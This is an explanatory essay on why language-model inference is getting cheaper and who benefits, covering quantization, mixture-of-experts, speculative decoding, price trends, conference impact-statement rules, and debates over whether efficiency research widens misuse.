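# Cheaper language models: who gains the power to misuse them, and who gains access to their benefits

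## What it costs to run a language model, and how the cost falls

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a model once, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models. Running the trained model to produce an output is called inference, and it costs money every time someone asks the model a question. Researchers who work on inference efficiency try to reduce this recurring cost, and much of their work also applies to models that generate images, voices and video.

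People disagree about whether cheaper inference is good for society, because a lower price helps everyone who uses a model, whatever their purpose. A propaganda outfit, a rural clinic, a person who makes sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) and a pupil without a tutor can all run a model they could not afford last year. Some researchers think efficiency work adds negligible risk, some think it puts misuse within more people's reach, and some put most weight on the help it brings to people who now go without. Knowing where the money goes when a model runs helps in judging between these views, since some savings are available to anyone with a laptop while others apply only in data centres.

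A hosted model runs on a provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can see requests and refuse them. An open-weight model's developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download and run. An on-device model runs on the user's phone or laptop and needs no internet connection. These categories overlap. Many open-weight models are far too big for a phone, and companies host them for paying customers.

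### What happens when a model produces a word

Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A 750-word page of English is roughly 1,000 tokens. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer multiplies them by large tables of weights. The final result gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. A 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes through the weights.

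Processing the prompt costs less per token than writing the answer. The prompt's tokens all exist at the start, so the hardware can process them together, while each output token depends on the one before it. This largely explains why providers charge several times more for output than for input. The prompt pass also builds a key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far and saves later passes from recomputing them. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes one compute-intensive pass over the prompt, followed by repeated reading and extending of the cache as the output grows. Long conversations need large caches, and every user needs a separate one.

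### The arithmetic of memory and speed

A model with 8 billion parameters can be treated as having 8 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights take up 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, they take up 4 GB. Real files are a little larger. For example, if every group of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scaling factor, the 4-bit version needs 4.5 bits per weight, or 4.5 GB in total. On a phone, the KV cache and operating system also need memory. A phone with 8 GB can hold the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit one.

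Speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. The weights are too numerous to stay on the processor itself, so it has to fetch all of them again for each token. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, describes the consequence: both the delay and the energy per token grow with the number of bytes the processor reads. For a phone with 50 GB/s of bandwidth and the 4-bit model, the sum is

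50 GB per second ÷ 4 GB per token ≈ 12 tokens per second,

or about nine words a second, which is faster than most people read. That is a ceiling, and real software falls somewhat short of it. The 16-bit version, on a phone that could hold it, would manage about three tokens a second. A data-centre chip with 3,000 GB/s would reach 750 on the 4-bit version.

Computation barely limits speed here. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 billion operations per token, or about 200 billion a second at 12 tokens a second. Recent phone chips can perform trillions of operations a second, so their arithmetic units are idle most of the time, a situation engineers call memory-bound.

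A provider can use the idle units by batching, in which the chip fetches a block of weights and applies it to many users' requests before fetching the next block. Suppose a data-centre chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 3,000 GB a second. Reading the 16 GB model once takes about 5.3 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 16 microseconds. The chip can therefore compute one token for each of about 330 users during a single read, and the cost of the read is split among them. Actual batches are often smaller, because each user's KV cache takes up memory and must be read separately, and because large batches slow down everyone's answer.

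Batching requests lowers a provider's costs but not the cost of running a model on a phone, which normally serves one person at a time. Providers' prices reflect the value of filling their hardware. Anthropic halves its models' prices for batch jobs, and Doubleword, which hosts other developers' open-weight models, charges half its real-time output rate to customers who can wait up to 24 hours.

### Who gets the saving from each method

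**Quantization** means storing each weight with fewer bits. It helps everyone, and it is the main reason an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a phone. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into groups and gives each group its own scale, set by its largest weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and the others all lie between −0.04 and 0.04. Seven equal steps from zero to 0.7 are 0.1 apart, so every weight except the largest rounds to zero.

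Much recent research deals with such outliers. Multiplying a layer's incoming numbers by a matrix and its weights by the inverse of that matrix leaves the output unchanged, so researchers choose a matrix that spreads the outlier across the whole group before rounding. Most competitive published 4-bit methods now start this way, according to Jokar, though companies use the step less consistently in the large models they release. Several of the 4-bit mixture-of-experts models released in 2025 and 2026 skip it for their weights and rely on finer scales, on keeping sensitive parts at higher precision, or on training with the rounding already in place.

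Quantizing a finished model takes no retraining and only a small sample of data, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can do it without the developer's help or permission (a later section covers how compression affects a model's safety behaviour). Providers can speed up computation further by also quantizing activations, the intermediate numbers that flow between layers, because chips have faster circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. This helps when computation is the limit, as in large batches and long prompts, so a lone user with a short question benefits little.

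**Pruning** removes weights that contribute little to the output. Cutting out whole layers or blocks produces a smaller model that runs faster on any machine. If pruning took the 8-billion-parameter model down to 6 billion, the 4-bit version would shrink to 3 GB and the phone's maximum speed would rise to about 16 tokens a second. The model would lose some quality, which further training can partly restore. Setting scattered individual weights to zero achieves much less, since ordinary hardware multiplies by zero no faster than by any other number. Pruning mainly helps fit a model onto a cheaper machine, though it also saves providers money.

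**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model learns either from text that the large one wrote or from the large one's full set of probabilities for each next token, which carries more information than the single token that followed. Unlike quantization, distillation needs an organisation with substantial computing resources to pay for a training run. If that organisation publishes the result, every later user gets a small model that performs better than its size would suggest. Distillation is useful both for models that run on phones and for providers' cheap tiers.

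Providers and phone owners have different interests when it comes to **mixture-of-experts** models. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, built a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion per token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, counts this as an 18-fold cut in computation per token.

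But the other 634 billion weights still have to be available, because the model may use any of them for the next token. At 4 bits per weight, the full set takes about 335 GB, and phones typically have between 8 and 16 GB of memory. Keeping the weights on a disk and fetching experts as needed would be too slow. The 37 billion weights used for each token come to 18.5 GB, so a drive that reads 5 GB a second could take nearly four seconds per token.

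DeepSeek (2026) has since gone further in the same direction with V4.1-Flash, the smallest member of a new family. It has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. According to the announcement, its KV cache needs a quarter of the fast memory that the previous generation's did. The announcement also invites customers who are planning deployments on 2,000 GPUs (the chips that run most models) to get in touch. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* points out that the company published no hardware requirement for people who want to run the model themselves. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 276 GB, so almost nobody can run the model at home, even though it is fully open-weight.

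Price data are consistent with this. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared open-weight models by what it costs to reach a given score on a test of difficult science questions. Mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at moderate and high scores, and dense models at the lowest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, since the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and better in other ways. Still, it makes sense that small models stay dense, because routing adds overhead and splitting an already small network may leave each expert too small to be useful.

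**Speculative decoding** gets several tokens out of one pass through the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, which takes little longer than producing a single token because reading the weights is the slow step. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own token. Suppose a phone pairs the 4 GB model with a 0.25 GB draft model that guesses four tokens per round. Each round reads 5 GB, so the phone completes ten rounds a second, and if each round yields three tokens on average, the speed rises from 12 tokens a second to 30. The technique needs slightly more memory, so it never helps a model fit, but it makes a model that already fits more pleasant to use. It also lowers a provider's costs, though usually by less than the phone example suggests, because a provider with full batches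 has less spare computing capacity for checking guesses. OpenAI reported that improvements to its draft model raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 percent.

Providers also cut costs through better engineering. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to rewrite the low-level code that runs on its chips, and this, together with related work, reduced the cost of serving by 20 percent. The company also routes requests so that fewer machines sit idle, and it stores the results of processing recurring prompts. Outsiders benefit from these savings only if the provider lowers its prices.

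### How prices have moved

When OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it charged $60 per million tokens. By February 2025, Google offered Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, at $0.10 per million input tokens. Du highlights this 600-fold fall, then splits the market into tiers and finds that prices halve every 1.1 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the market, with no clear trend among flagships. The lack of a trend among flagships is partly a result of how Du defines them. A flagship must be priced above $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the category.

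Prices per token can also mislead, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model that costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens costs five times as much to run. Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of completing an entire benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

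Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year. For models that offered the best value when they appeared, the estimate was 5.3-fold on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On software engineering it was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90 percent interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which is compatible with no fall. Earlier estimates were larger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and the underlying analysis found rates of up to 1,000-fold a year on some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the use of extra tokens, which a per-token price leaves out, and partly to their later starting date and larger sample.

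The price of running a model can fall because chips improve, because competition reduces profit margins, or because models and software need less computation for the same result. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so there is little room for a markup. Prices for the best-value open models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. After dividing out a 30 percent yearly fall in hardware costs, a decline of about threefold a year remained, which the researchers treat as algorithmic progress.

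That threefold figure is less robust than it looks. It comes from 30 to 35 observations of best-value models. When the same researchers included every open-weight model, the fall on science questions was only 1.2-fold a year, and it disappeared after the hardware adjustment. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed, which is plausible. A buyer who always picks the best-value model does see the faster rate, but models in general do not improve that quickly.

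The price also fell at very different rates, dropping 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores and 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. So capability that was recently at the frontier gets cheaper much faster than basic capability, which was already cheap. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80 percent price cut for its small Luna model and, in a comparison OpenAI chose, put the cost of a task at about 6 percent of what comparable frontier models had cost a year before. That 17-fold fall is within the range above.

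Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. It rose even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell, because the model that holds the record tends to be larger and to reason at greater length. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but improving the score by 1 percent takes a hundred times more inference, so reaching the new record costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did.

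Suppose the best model does a task for $1 this year. Under these two trends, a buyer content with the same quality might pay 14 cents next year, while one who insists on the new best model might pay $5. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in late 2024 to run o3 at a high setting on a set of reasoning puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if frontier costs keep rising, access to the best models may narrow to users with large budgets.

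The spread in list prices for language models had become wide by the second half of 2026. The prices for frontier models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price list of late September.

| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | 0.30 | 1.20 | DataNorth |
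| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 | DataNorth |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731, hosted by Doubleword | 0.09 | 0.18 | Doubleword |

Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna. Writing a thousand pages of 750 words takes about a million tokens, which costs $40 with Fable and 50 cents with Luna, not counting prompts and any reasoning tokens. Flagship prices are not far below the $60 per million tokens that GPT-3 cost in 2020. Flagship models have changed more in what they can do than in price.

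Prices sometimes rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the peak-hour output price of its V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The company said the change was meant to allocate its resources more reasonably. The model had not become less efficient. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* set off-peak rates at half the peak rates, as one would expect from a provider short of hardware at busy times. Because V4-Flash is an open-weight model, other companies can host it and set their own prices, and Doubleword charges about a seventh of DeepSeek's August peak price for a version of it. The provider of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it, but users of an open-weight model can switch to the cheapest host.

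An on-device model has no price per token and uses only electricity and time. If the phone in the earlier example draws 5 watts, a million tokens take 22 hours and about 0.11 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents at most household rates. That is fast enough for occasional answers, but anyone who wants text in bulk has to buy more hardware or use a hosted model. The models that consumer devices can run keep improving, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open model that runs on a consumer graphics card is a year or less behind the frontier.

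How fast inference will keep getting cheaper is much less certain than the usual headline rates imply. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected four estimates of algorithmic efficiency and found that they differ by an order of magnitude. Three imply that the computation needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.2 a year. The fourth, from experiments that retrained older model designs, implies a fall of only about 9 percent a year, excluding the gains that appear at large scale. It concerns training rather than inference, but if something similar holds for inference, the small models that fit on phones would benefit least. Even the threefold estimate from open-weight prices has a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Over five years, the low end compounds to a ninefold saving and the high end to one of about 14,000-fold.

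## The view that efficiency research adds no risk worth counting

Many of the researchers who make language models cheaper to run hold that their own papers add little or nothing to the models' risks. They usually defend this view in a few sentences near the end of a technical paper, in the kind of social impact statement that one of the largest AI conferences began to require in 2020. Those sentences contain three arguments: the method is generic, it creates no new capability, and the models it works on are already public. Authors often combine these arguments, but it helps to consider them separately because they have different weaknesses.

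### What the conference asks authors to disclose

Everyone who submits a paper to the NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) conference has to fill in a checklist, in which the organisers tell authors to point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful use. For example, someone who improves the quality of generative models may reasonably mention that the improvement could help people make deepfakes for disinformation, but someone who invents a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster. This wording appears in the checklist that Gong, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) attached to *Express Language Modeling*, a paper on processing long texts. Both examples were in the checklist by 2024.

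The checklist replaced a stricter rule from 2020, when NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement on its possible consequences for society, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper over the statement alone. Researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply to them. That waiver plausibly led to the deepfake example, since both excuse people whose work is far from any application.

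The problems that Prunkl and colleagues found with the 2020 rule also make the best case for such an exemption. The uses of foundational research are hard to foresee, because one machine-learning technique can have a huge range of applications and computer scientists aren't trained to predict them. When a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed projects, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Compulsory statements can also lead researchers to treat ethics as a formality. If researchers respond this way when forced to speculate, it makes sense to excuse those who know the least about how their work will be used. Prunkl and colleagues instead wanted authors to get clearer guidance and outside experts to join the reviewers.

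In 2021 NeurIPS relaxed the rule, encouraging authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer requiring it. It also introduced the checklist, ethics guidelines, and a stronger ethics review that could by itself get a paper rejected. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's accepted papers and found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of them, or 32.9 percent. Statements in the main text had a median length of 113 words, down from 136 the year before.

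The rule has changed little since. NeurIPS (2025) told authors they did not need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider potential harms, and NeurIPS (2026) repeats this in its handbook. Authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" to the checklist's question on impacts should explain why.

The 2026 wording protects efficiency researchers less than it seems to. The deepfake example concerns faster training, not cheaper inference. Compressing a finished model until it runs on a phone falls somewhere between the two examples, because the method is generic but gives the phone's owner a better generator than the phone could run before.

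The handbook also contains a code of ethics, and the checklist has a separate question on whether the research conforms to it in every respect. Under the code, researchers should say whether their approach could facilitate fraud or harassment, or help someone impersonate public figures and influence politics. The code has no exemption for generic methods, so an author could follow the checklist's deepfake example and still fall short of the code.

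The organisers also list "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the ways to mitigate harm, next to gated release and monitoring for misuse. They don't explain which harms they have in mind, though they may mean energy use. Liu and colleagues found only five statements in their sample of 231 that reported a mitigation already carried out, and one of those mitigations was an algorithm that reduced the computation needed for training. But gated release works by limiting who can use a model, and greater accessibility does the opposite, so efficiency can't remedy every harm the list is meant to address.

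### What efficiency researchers write

In 2023 a team compressed language models to under 4.75 bits per weight with almost no loss of quality. The researchers acknowledged that language models can do serious harm, for instance by generating spam, but they expected the marginal effect of their method to be positive or neutral because the models they compressed were already openly available.

In 2024 another team compressed models further, to between 1 and 2.5 bits per weight. They expected the main effect, good and bad, to come from running better models on laptops and phones. They hoped for translation without an internet connection, assistants that keep private data on the device, and free software whose makers have no server bills. The risks they listed were spam, accidental misuse and economic disruption. They argued that these risks have an upper bound because the method creates no new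 capabilities. In their checklist they added that a compressed model is usually less capable than the original, and so less risky.

In May 2026 a team presented a system that runs a compressed model on the graphics chip while the computer's main processor corrects the compression errors. Asked about broader impacts, the team replied that the work concerned efficient inference and that it foresaw no particular effect on society. In September another team gave a much fuller answer about its form of speculative decoding, which raised a small model's speed on mathematics problems from 38 tokens a second to 92. The team expected gains in education, programming and scientific work, but warned that cheaper and faster generation could make it easier to produce spam, phishing messages, disinformation and fake reviews in bulk. It argued that these risks are not unique to its method, and recommended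 that future efficiency research test whether acceleration changes the scale of misuse or how easily people can detect it.

That last statement hardly belongs to the no-risk view, although it uses one of the same defences. Four papers are too few to show how common each position is. Liu and colleagues' sample gives a better idea of the field's habits, though it covers all of machine learning and dates from 2021. In 7.8 percent of the statements, authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. In 14 percent they described malicious users, and in 11 percent they proposed a way to reduce the harm.

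### "The method is generic"

The deepfake exemption rests on this argument, which is convincing for some papers. Nobody expects the designer of a faster memory chip to discuss fraud. Gong and colleagues developed a method that speeds up attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, by keeping only a small, representative part of the KV cache. On a text of 512,000 tokens, it handled this step 61 times faster than a widely used exact implementation. The method would help a lawyer searching through contracts or a programmer with a large codebase, but it doesn't lead directly to deepfakes, so a paragraph on disinformation would add nothing useful to the paper.

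But a generic method doesn't help everyone equally. Faster processing of long inputs mostly benefits people with a lot to read, which could include a police force sifting through intercepted messages. Speculative decoding benefits people who generate a lot of text. Quantization most helps people who run models on their own machines, where no provider can refuse a request. An author can tell this from how the method works, without predicting anything about society. So the argument excuses authors from guessing at distant applications, but not from describing who benefits most.

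A related defence is that a paper only shares the harms of its subfield. Liu and colleagues often found authors using this defence, both to claim that their paper added no new harm and to decline responsibility for reducing existing harms. In 14 of 96 ethics reviews, reviewers also placed the problem in the wider field, sometimes as a reason not to reject the paper. But one reviewer did not accept this answer, complaining that researchers whose method needed a lot of data had in effect replied that every other method did too.

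The trouble is that small contributions add up. Suppose that a hundred equally useful papers produced the threefold yearly fall in cost that the price data for open-weight models suggested. Each would have lowered the cost by 1.1 percent, and each team could truthfully write that its effect was negligible. Together they would have cut the cost by two-thirds in a year. This seems a good reason not to blame any one team, or to demand a long statement from each. It gives no support to the claim that efficiency research as a whole has a negligible effect. That would need an assessment of the whole field, which no author of a single technical paper is in a position to write. (Whether holding back one method would achieve anything is a separate question, taken up later.)

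### "The method creates no new capability"

The 2024 team's upper bound is the most precise claim in any of these statements, and it is partly right. If a model cannot give useful instructions for building a weapon, compressing it will not change that. The mistake is to treat a limit on what one use can do as a limit on total harm. Roughly,

total harm = number of misusers × uses per misuser × average harm per use.

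A method that adds no capability doesn't make the worst possible single use any worse, but it can still increase the number of people who misuse a model and how often each of them does so. If 1,000 fraudsters send 100 machine-written messages each, and after a fall in cost 2,000 of them send 500 each, the total rises from 100,000 messages to a million, although no message is more persuasive than before.

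The total harm might rise by much less than tenfold. Victims have limited attention and money, and spam filters improve as they process more spam, so the average harm per message could fall as the volume grows. Cost may also never have limited the fraudsters, in which case neither the number of messages nor the total harm would change. These are empirical questions that the claim about capabilities doesn't settle. The upper bound holds only if cheaper access leaves the amount of misuse unchanged, which is the point in dispute.

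Even if efficiency research creates no capability that is new to the world, it can give people capabilities their own hardware couldn't support before. The 2024 team found that a 13-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bits per weight performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. At those precisions, the larger model's weights take up 3.25 GB and the smaller model's take up 14 GB. Someone with 4 GB to spare on their device can therefore run a model of a quality that used to need more than four times the weight memory.

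The further claim that compression makes a model less capable, and so less risky, was fair for crude methods, but it has become weaker as researchers have reduced the loss of capability, which is the purpose of their work. The 2023 team had already come close to the original model's quality, and the system presented in May 2026 is designed to repair the remaining loss.

Some efficiency methods also raise test scores. In *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blend the weights of a small model that reasons at length with those of a terser one, layer by layer and without further training. Their best merged model averaged 48.8 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 47.3 percent for the longer-reasoning model and 29.8 percent for the terser one. The 1.5-point gain is small. The change in length matters more, because the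 merged model's answers averaged 2,126 tokens, against 5,276 for the longer-reasoning model. A user can now make about two and a half attempts at a problem with the output tokens that one attempt used to take. On tasks where the user can check the answer, extra attempts mean more successes, so users can turn some of the savings into better performance.

### "The models are already public"

This argument is about marginal risk, the harm that something adds beyond what people could already do. It holds that if anyone can download a model, a way to run it more cheaply gives nobody a new ability. That is true only of people who could already run the model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, several times what any consumer graphics card holds. In 2025 researchers compressed such a model to 2 bits per weight and ran it at about 20 tokens a second on a single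 24 GB gaming card. The original version ran out of memory on the same card, so someone with only that card could download the original weights but not run them.

The 2023 team's recommendations show the same thing on smaller machines. For a laptop with 8 GB of memory, they suggested a 13-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight or less. At 16 bits, that model's weights take up 26 GB. As the team said, this benefits people with cheap hardware, but it does so by letting them run a model they couldn't run before, which increases the number of people who can run it.

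A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the laptop's owner could have rented the model instead. At well under a dollar per million tokens, almost anyone with a bank card can use a model far too large for their own computer. That narrows the gap considerably. For someone who could already afford a hosted model, the benefit of compression is being able to run a model at home, where no company sees the requests. A clinic with confidential records and a person making sexual images of a classmate both have reason to value that privacy.

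The argument applies only to open-weight models. Speculative decoding and better attention methods also make closed models cheaper to serve, and the public doesn't have the weights of those models. Cheaper access to a closed model gives people access they didn't have before, though the provider still controls it.

Another difficulty is that the 2023 team was writing about the open models of that year, but anyone can apply a published method, or its successors, to weights released years later. Responsibility for those later models arguably lies with the developers who release them. When deciding whether to release weights, those developers should not assume that only people with today's expensive hardware will be able to run them.

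## The view that cheaper models put misuse within more people's reach

One efficiency paper may change little, but some AI policy researchers study the effect of falling costs over many years. They hold that as costs fall, more people gain capabilities that only a few rich companies had before, and that some of those people will use them to do harm. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) sets out a simple model of how this happens.

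### How a capability spreads

The model concerns training. Money buys computation, and computation buys performance, which here means a direct measure such as how well a language model predicts text. In an earlier and longer version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues write this as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the investment in dollars, fₕ converts dollars into computation, and fₐ converts computation into performance p. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ.

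As a result, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, when someone with $1,000 could train a more capable one.

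Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls fourfold a year. A company with $10 million could train such a model in about 1.7 years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in about 6.6 years. But the company that spends $100 million benefits from the same progress. By the time the smaller company catches up, the leader can train models that would cost $1 billion at today's efficiency, and it may have discovered a more dangerous capability. So new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first among the biggest spenders and then spread to developers with less money.

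Some dangers, however, could first appear in a small laboratory. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

The value of the leader's advantage also depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model improves little on that, and latecomers catch up. Some kinds of misuse probably have a similar ceiling. Once a cloned voice fools the victim's relatives, a fraudster gains little from a better one, and only the access effect matters. Hacking is more of a contest, in which a small advantage over the other side can decide the outcome.

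Pilz and colleagues assume that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, since large companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret. The third matters more here, because hardly anyone who uses a language model has trained one.

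### From training a model to running one

Both effects carry over if i stands for spending on inference. The price data in the first section show them at work.

In the example above, the hobbyist has to wait 6.6 years before $10,000 will pay for the training. If another company publishes the weights of a model with the same capability before then, the hobbyist no longer has to wait or pay for training, and needs only a machine that can run the model. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the release of weights as an immediate and irreversible spread of whatever the model can do. Cheaper training means some developer can afford to build and publish such a model sooner. Cheaper inference lets more people run it once it is out.

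Cheaper inference also cannot give anyone a more capable model than the best one they can access. Once they can afford that model, further savings pay only for more use, such as extra messages or attempts at breaking into a network. A training budget buys one model, whereas someone with an inference budget has to choose between using a better model and using a model more. A spammer may prefer a mediocre model that writes a million messages, while a hacker may prefer a strong model that makes a few good attempts.

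Efficiency methods differ in which effect they produce. In an essay on DeepSeek's V3 model, Epoch AI notes that distillation mostly has an access effect, because it makes existing performance cheaper. V3's architectural changes should improve performance even in the largest training runs, so they also help leading developers move ahead. By the same reasoning, compressing a published model until it fits on a laptop has almost purely an access effect. If the worry is that ordinary people will catch up with the frontier, compression and distillation deserve more attention than most other efficiency work.

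### Why the gap might close

Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead unless they reach a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that the advantage will shrink even if those companies keep raising their spending exponentially. (Gundlach and Lynch also worked on the price study in the first section.)

They start from a formula that other researchers fitted to past training runs:

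loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is the computation used in training and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. No amount of computation removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30 percent of whatever loss remains above it. If a model starts 1.0 above the floor, three tenfold increases bring it down to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34, so each step gains less than the one before.

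Gundlach and colleagues first compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every training run with one who starts at the same amount but increases spending 3.6-fold a year. The gap in loss widens at first because the second developer uses far more computation. With their figures, the gap peaks after a little over three years. It then narrows because better chips and algorithms let the first developer do more with $1,000, at a scale where added computation still lowers loss a lot. An older version of the formula for loss puts the peak at about ten years.

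The gap closes much faster for someone who only wants to run a model. The researchers imagine a user who can pay one cent per million tokens, and they assume that prices fall ninefold a year, so each year the user can run a model nine times larger. Developers who follow the formula increase the training data in step with the model's size, so a model nine times larger takes 81 times as much computation to train. Better training algorithms multiply that by 2.8, for a total of about 230. By the same measure, the best model's computation grows only 14-fold a year, so the gap shrinks 16-fold a year. A user who starts with models trained on a thousandth of the leader's computation would catch up in about two and a half years.

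That result depends heavily on the ninefold fall in price. The later price study found that prices for the best-value open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate catching up takes nearly five years. The calculation also covers only models that answer without long reasoning. It implies that the price per token of running the best model falls about fourfold a year, but the cost of running the best model on a whole benchmark has been rising, as the first section showed. A user with a fixed budget may therefore catch up on quick answers but still fall behind on long tasks such as planning a cyberattack.

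The formula also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Predicting such text involves a limited number of skills, so the leader eventually runs out of valuable ones to learn. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on text that other models wrote, which could teach skills that human writing doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their formula holds for such training, or for contests between opponents, where a tiny difference in loss might decide who wins.

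Their data partly support the prediction. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best came much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But scores on any test bunch together as they approach 100 percent, and prices per token can be misleading. When the researchers used the size of open models as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

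### How far behind the open models are

Several groups have measured the gap directly, by finding the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. Two are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their July 2026 results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The newest figures are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

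| Date | Source | Open-weight models | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Those that fit on one gaming card | General | 6–12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Any size | General | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Any size | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
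| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Any size | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The August 2025 figure matters most for people who run models at home. Epoch AI considered only models that fit, at 4 bits per weight, on the best gaming card of the time. By 2025 that card cost under $2,500 and could hold about 40 billion parameters. The average lag was between six and eight months on three of the four measures, and just over a year on the fourth, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers.

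These estimates assume texts of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, and the larger KV cache would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the same card unless the user also compresses the cache. So the lag was probably longer for hard problems. The figure is also more than a year old, and both small models and frontier models have improved a lot since.

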